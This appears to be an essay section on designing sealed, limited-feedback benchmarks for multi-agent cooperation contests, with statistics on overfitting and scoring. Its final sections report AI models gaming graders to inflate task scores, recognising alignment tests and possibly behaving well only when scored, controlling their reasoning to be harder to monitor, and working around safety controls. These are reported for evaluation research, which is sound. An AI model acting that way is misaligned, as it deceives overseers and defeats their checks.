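Governments and companies have begun building infrastructure for sealed tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency started a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers can't access. The programme begins with models that interpret images, not with agents that interact.

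*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters. This prevents a developer from training on the questions, but adaptive overfitting would still be possible if the developer could test one version after another and see each score.

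Limiting the number of scored submissions also helps, though less. Cutting the allowance from 20 to eight reduces the luck in the best score by about a quarter. Organisers can also make the scores coarser by releasing only a total, rounding it, or using the Ladder to release only clear improvements. However, teams may then miss small but real improvements, and teams with little computing power of their own lose their main source of feedback. Teams can also easily weaken submission limits by opening extra accounts or copying the leaders.

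Allowing only one final entry removes the advantage of submitting three and counting the best. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with this rule, in which agents competed for resources in a large game world. But with only one entry, a single programming error can ruin a team's result. The second-placed Melting Pot team, for example, found on the last day that it had confused two colours. A final check on the public scenarios, with time to fix errors, would reduce this risk without revealing anything about the sealed scenarios.

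Once organisers publish sealed scores, entrants can use them to tune agents for the next contest. Introducing new co-players in each round makes the old scores less useful for tuning. Producing them takes a lot of work, since the Melting Pot organisers had to specify each co-player's behaviour, train it, and check it over 10 to 30 episodes. Changing the co-players also makes results from different years harder to compare, so organisers should run a few unchanged agents in both rounds. If the new co-players are made by the same narrow method as the old ones, an agent may still be fitted to features they share.

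Disclosing the number of submissions takes almost no effort. A reader who knows that a score was the best of eight can roughly estimate how much of it is due to luck. The International Network's guide goes further and recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. It also endorses preregistration, which includes settling the experiments and drafting the report before receiving the model. But submission counts don't include tests that a team ran on its own computers, and organisers can rarely verify those.

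Choe and colleagues also banned large automated searches for the best training settings and warned that they would investigate any setting tuned to several significant digits. Organizers of a cooperation contest could use a similar rule to ask why an agent switches tasks after exactly 170 steps, although a precise number can also have an innocent explanation.

### Other entrants as co-players

Cross-play is better evidence for a claim about unfamiliar agents than a test with the organisers' own co-players. It needs more computing, because 20 finalists form 190 pairs, before counting larger groups.

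Cross-play scores also depend on who enters. In the contest that Choe and colleagues describe, all 128 agents in a game first ran the same team's program. In the final, nine programs shared each game, and each controlled 14 agents. The best team's task completion rate rose from 17.1% to 25.2%. They explain that strong opponents can get in the way, so a strong program may score lower when it faces only copies of itself. The top five teams kept their order, unlike the leaders in the Concordia contest.

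A cross-play score depends on the other finalists, so it is hard to compare across years and even harder to use as support for a safety claim. Those finalists also want to win a contest and may have used the same language model and similar methods, whereas people and commercial agents may behave quite differently. Cross-play therefore works best alongside sealed scenarios with known co-players, which show what kind of partner caused a failure.

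### What to report beside the average

Organisers should calculate confidence intervals over scenarios as well as episodes. These intervals are wide, so the contest may end without a clear winner. They also apply only to co-players like those in the test.

Reporting the co-players' return beside the focal return shows harm that the ranking would hide. A low return can be normal, as with the altruists in Clean Up, so organisers should run a simple cooperative agent in the same scenario for comparison, although this requires extra episodes. If the co-players earn 12 with that agent and 3 with a contest entry, the entry has probably harmed them.

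Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several welfare measures would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal return alone. As alternatives to the total return, they mention Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' returns, and Rawlsian welfare, which is usually the return of the worst-off player. The earlier Territory example, in which two focal agents eliminate a co-player and divide its walls, shows why the choice of measure matters.

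| | Returns of the three players | Focal average | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 60 | 8,000 | 20 |
| After the attack | 30, 30, 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Only the product and the lowest return reveal the harm, but both are useless if one co-player earns nothing no matter what happens. A team could also raise the lowest return by giving up large gains that everyone else would have made.

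Ranking teams separately in each substrate rewards breadth, but each ranking depends on fewer scenarios, so it is noisier. For a safety claim, the agent's lowest substrate score may be more useful than its rank, because it shows where the agent is weakest. Noise tends to make that lowest score too low, but this errs on the side of caution.

### The case for more feedback

Critics can argue that such limits slow progress to prevent a minor problem. Large Kaggle contests and the rebuilt image tests showed little harm from reuse, and AI research agents improved more when they were given consistent hidden scores than when they measured their own progress. Limits on feedback also favour wealthy teams, which can build their own test sets.

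Feedback can also make agents safer, because a developer who learns only that an agent failed a sealed test doesn't know what to repair. One of the co-authors who replied to nostalgebraist said that testing many snapshots helps because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. A history of tests on early snapshots and similar past models therefore gave some reassurance that a single final test could not. The co-author also found many small, improvised tests more informative than a few large standard ones.

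These are good reasons to give developers plenty of feedback, and organisers can do so while keeping the final test sealed. If the safety claim rests only on the sealed score, inflated feedback scores do little damage, so organisers can allow many submissions. The main drawback is that they must build scenarios that nobody can use for development.

A harder problem arises when an agent fails the sealed test. As nostalgebraist notes, the company will try to fix the fault, so the test will guide development after all. The repaired agent then needs a second sealed set, which may double the cost. nostalgebraist suggests giving feedback from some evaluations much less often, ideally only once, when the work is finished.

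A contest with both feedback and sealed scenarios would also help to show whether adaptive overfitting really is a minor problem in cooperation contests.

### A contest with 60 scenarios

Suppose organisers build five substrates with 12 scenarios each. Every scenario has its own type of co-player. For each substrate, they randomly choose four scenarios to publish, two to use for feedback and six to keep sealed. This gives 20 public, 10 feedback and 30 sealed scenarios. Each team may make eight scored submissions and sees only its total score on the feedback scenarios. It then chooses one final entry, which the organisers run on the sealed scenarios.

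Half the scenarios are sealed, more than the 20–30% that the International Network's guide suggests. The guide also says that the absolute size of each set matters more than its share, and 20–30% of such a small pool would be only 12 to 18 scenarios.

The table assumes, as before, that a team's eight versions are equally good and that scores vary independently between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3.

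| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a feedback score | 0.3 / √10 | 0.095 |
| Inflation of the best of eight feedback scores | 0.095 × 1.42 | 0.135 |
| Possible inflation if teams saw a score for each substrate | (0.3 / √2) × 1.42 | 0.30 |
| Standard error of a sealed score | 0.3 / √30 | 0.055 |
| Difference needed to tell two independent teams apart | 1.96 × √2 × 0.055 | 0.15 |

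If a team's best feedback score is 0.80, its agent's true average is probably about 0.67. The sealed score will be close to 0.67 on average, with a 95% interval of about ±0.11. Allowing 20 submissions instead of eight would raise the inflation on the feedback scenarios to 0.18 but leave the sealed score unbiased.

A difference of 0.15 between two teams' scores is large, about a seventh of the distance between the worst and best baselines on the Melting Pot scale. If the true difference were 0.15, the contest would detect it only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.22 for the contest to detect it four times out of five.

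Paired comparison can lower these figures. Because both teams face the same sealed scenarios, the organisers can subtract one team's score from the other's in each scenario and average the differences. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in three scenarios, and agent B scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Each agent's scores vary widely, but A is ahead by 0.1 every time. Subtracting the scores removes the variation that both agents share, such as the effect of a scenario being hard for everyone.

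If the two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ across n scenarios, the standard error of the average difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

With 30 scenarios and σ at 0.3, the teams' scores must differ by 0.15 to tell them apart if the correlation is zero, by 0.11 if it is 0.5, and by 0.07 if it is 0.8. Agents that use very different strategies may have a low or even negative correlation, in which case pairing helps little or not at all. Pairing also doesn't narrow the interval for either agent's own score, and a claim about a single agent depends on that interval.

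Reusing co-players would make the results less precise. If the 30 sealed scenarios used only ten types of co-player, with three scenarios per type and a correlation of 0.5 within a type, they would be about as informative as 15 independent scenarios. Two independent teams would then have to differ by 0.21.

The winner's sealed score would also be too high, even though nobody had received feedback on the sealed scenarios. If 20 equally good teams entered, the highest of their sealed scores would exceed the true average by about 0.10. This matters little for a prize, but a developer who cites the winning score in a safety claim would overstate the agent's ability. The organisers could correct this by testing the winner on a further set of scenarios. They could also use 20 of the sealed scenarios to choose the winner and report its score on the other ten, though that score would have a standard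 error of 0.095.

The benchmark would need only modest computing power. With 20 episodes of each scenario, a team would need at most 1,600 episodes for feedback and 600 for the final, while a Melting Pot team with three final entries used 12,240 in the final alone. Random variation between episodes would raise the standard error of the sealed score only from 0.055 to 0.057, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 within scenarios. Most of the effort would go into designing 60 different types of co-player.

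### What sealing can't fix

Sealed scenarios represent the organisers' pool, which may not represent the situations an agent will meet after release. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their 14 scenarios were all text-based and covered only a small part of the range of cooperative situations. An interval of ±0.11 around a sealed score does not include this uncertainty, and adding scenarios from the same pool would narrow the interval without reducing the uncertainty.

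Labelling scenarios by the skills they require can help reveal gaps. The organisers of the Concordia contest recorded which skills they expected each scenario to require before it began. *Beyond the high score* recommends more complete labels that overlap less, with enough scenarios for each. Organisers can also measure how much the final test resembles the public material. Choe and colleagues report that 22.3% of their tasks overlapped when they compared only the type of goal, but 2.1% when they also compared the details. A cooperation contest could publish similar figures for its co-players. If the overlap were high, the test would provide little evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar agents. If it were very low, the test might measure something nobody could have prepared for.

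Keeping a benchmark's tests secret makes it less likely that a model will find information that gives away the answers, but it doesn't close gaps in the automatic scoring that a model can exploit. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, calls the first problem "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming".

Exploiting the tests can raise a score substantially. OpenAI's playbook describes an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours of human work, but it fell to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests.

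Finding such cases usually requires examining what the agents did. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, encourages evaluators to publish transcripts so that others can look for cheating, and suggests sharing a representative subset of tasks if they want to hide the rest. In the 60-scenario design, the organisers could publish recordings from the public and feedback scenarios at the end of the contest, and give recordings from the sealed scenarios to an independent reviewer.

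A third problem is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a cooperation benchmark, it might treat co-players well only when it expects to be scored. Sealing hides a scenario's details, but the agent may still recognise a test from the game's artificial rules and fixed number of rounds.

OpenAI found that o3 and some newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or monitored as their reinforcement learning progressed, and that they did so in games as well as in formal evaluations. The playbook also describes an Apollo Research test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but this result is less reassuring than it first appears because the model showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples, compared with none in a control condition.

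An agent that never mentions a test may still have recognised it, as the International Network's guide warns. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Repeated internal testing could make the problem worse. If one version behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it recognises a test, both will pass, and the results will give the company no reason to prefer the safer one.

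More realistic tests would help. nostalgebraist recommends giving the model plausible work, realistic characters and files full of clutter, then checking repeatedly whether it believes the situation is real. Such realism is difficult to achieve in Clean Up but easier in a simulated negotiation between companies.

Monitoring an agent after release provides evidence a benchmark cannot, because the agent is then dealing with real users and real consequences. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If an agent misbehaved in one episode out of 10,000, independently across episodes, the 600 sealed episodes in the design above would have about a 6% chance of including at least one case.
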